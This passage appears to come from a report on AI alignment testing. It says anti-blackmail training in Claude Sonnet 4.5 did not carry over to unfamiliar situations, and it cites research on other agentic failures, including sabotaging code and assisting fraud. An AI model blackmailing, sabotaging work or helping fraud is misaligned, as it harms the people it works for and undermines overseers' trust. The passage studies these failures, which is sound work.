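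Anthropic has also seen alignment training fail to carry over in a released model. According to Kutasov and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on invented dilemmas like those in the tests, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no training on such dilemmas. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four other kinds of failure in advanced models acting on their own, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. A low score on the blackmail test would not have ruled out these failures.
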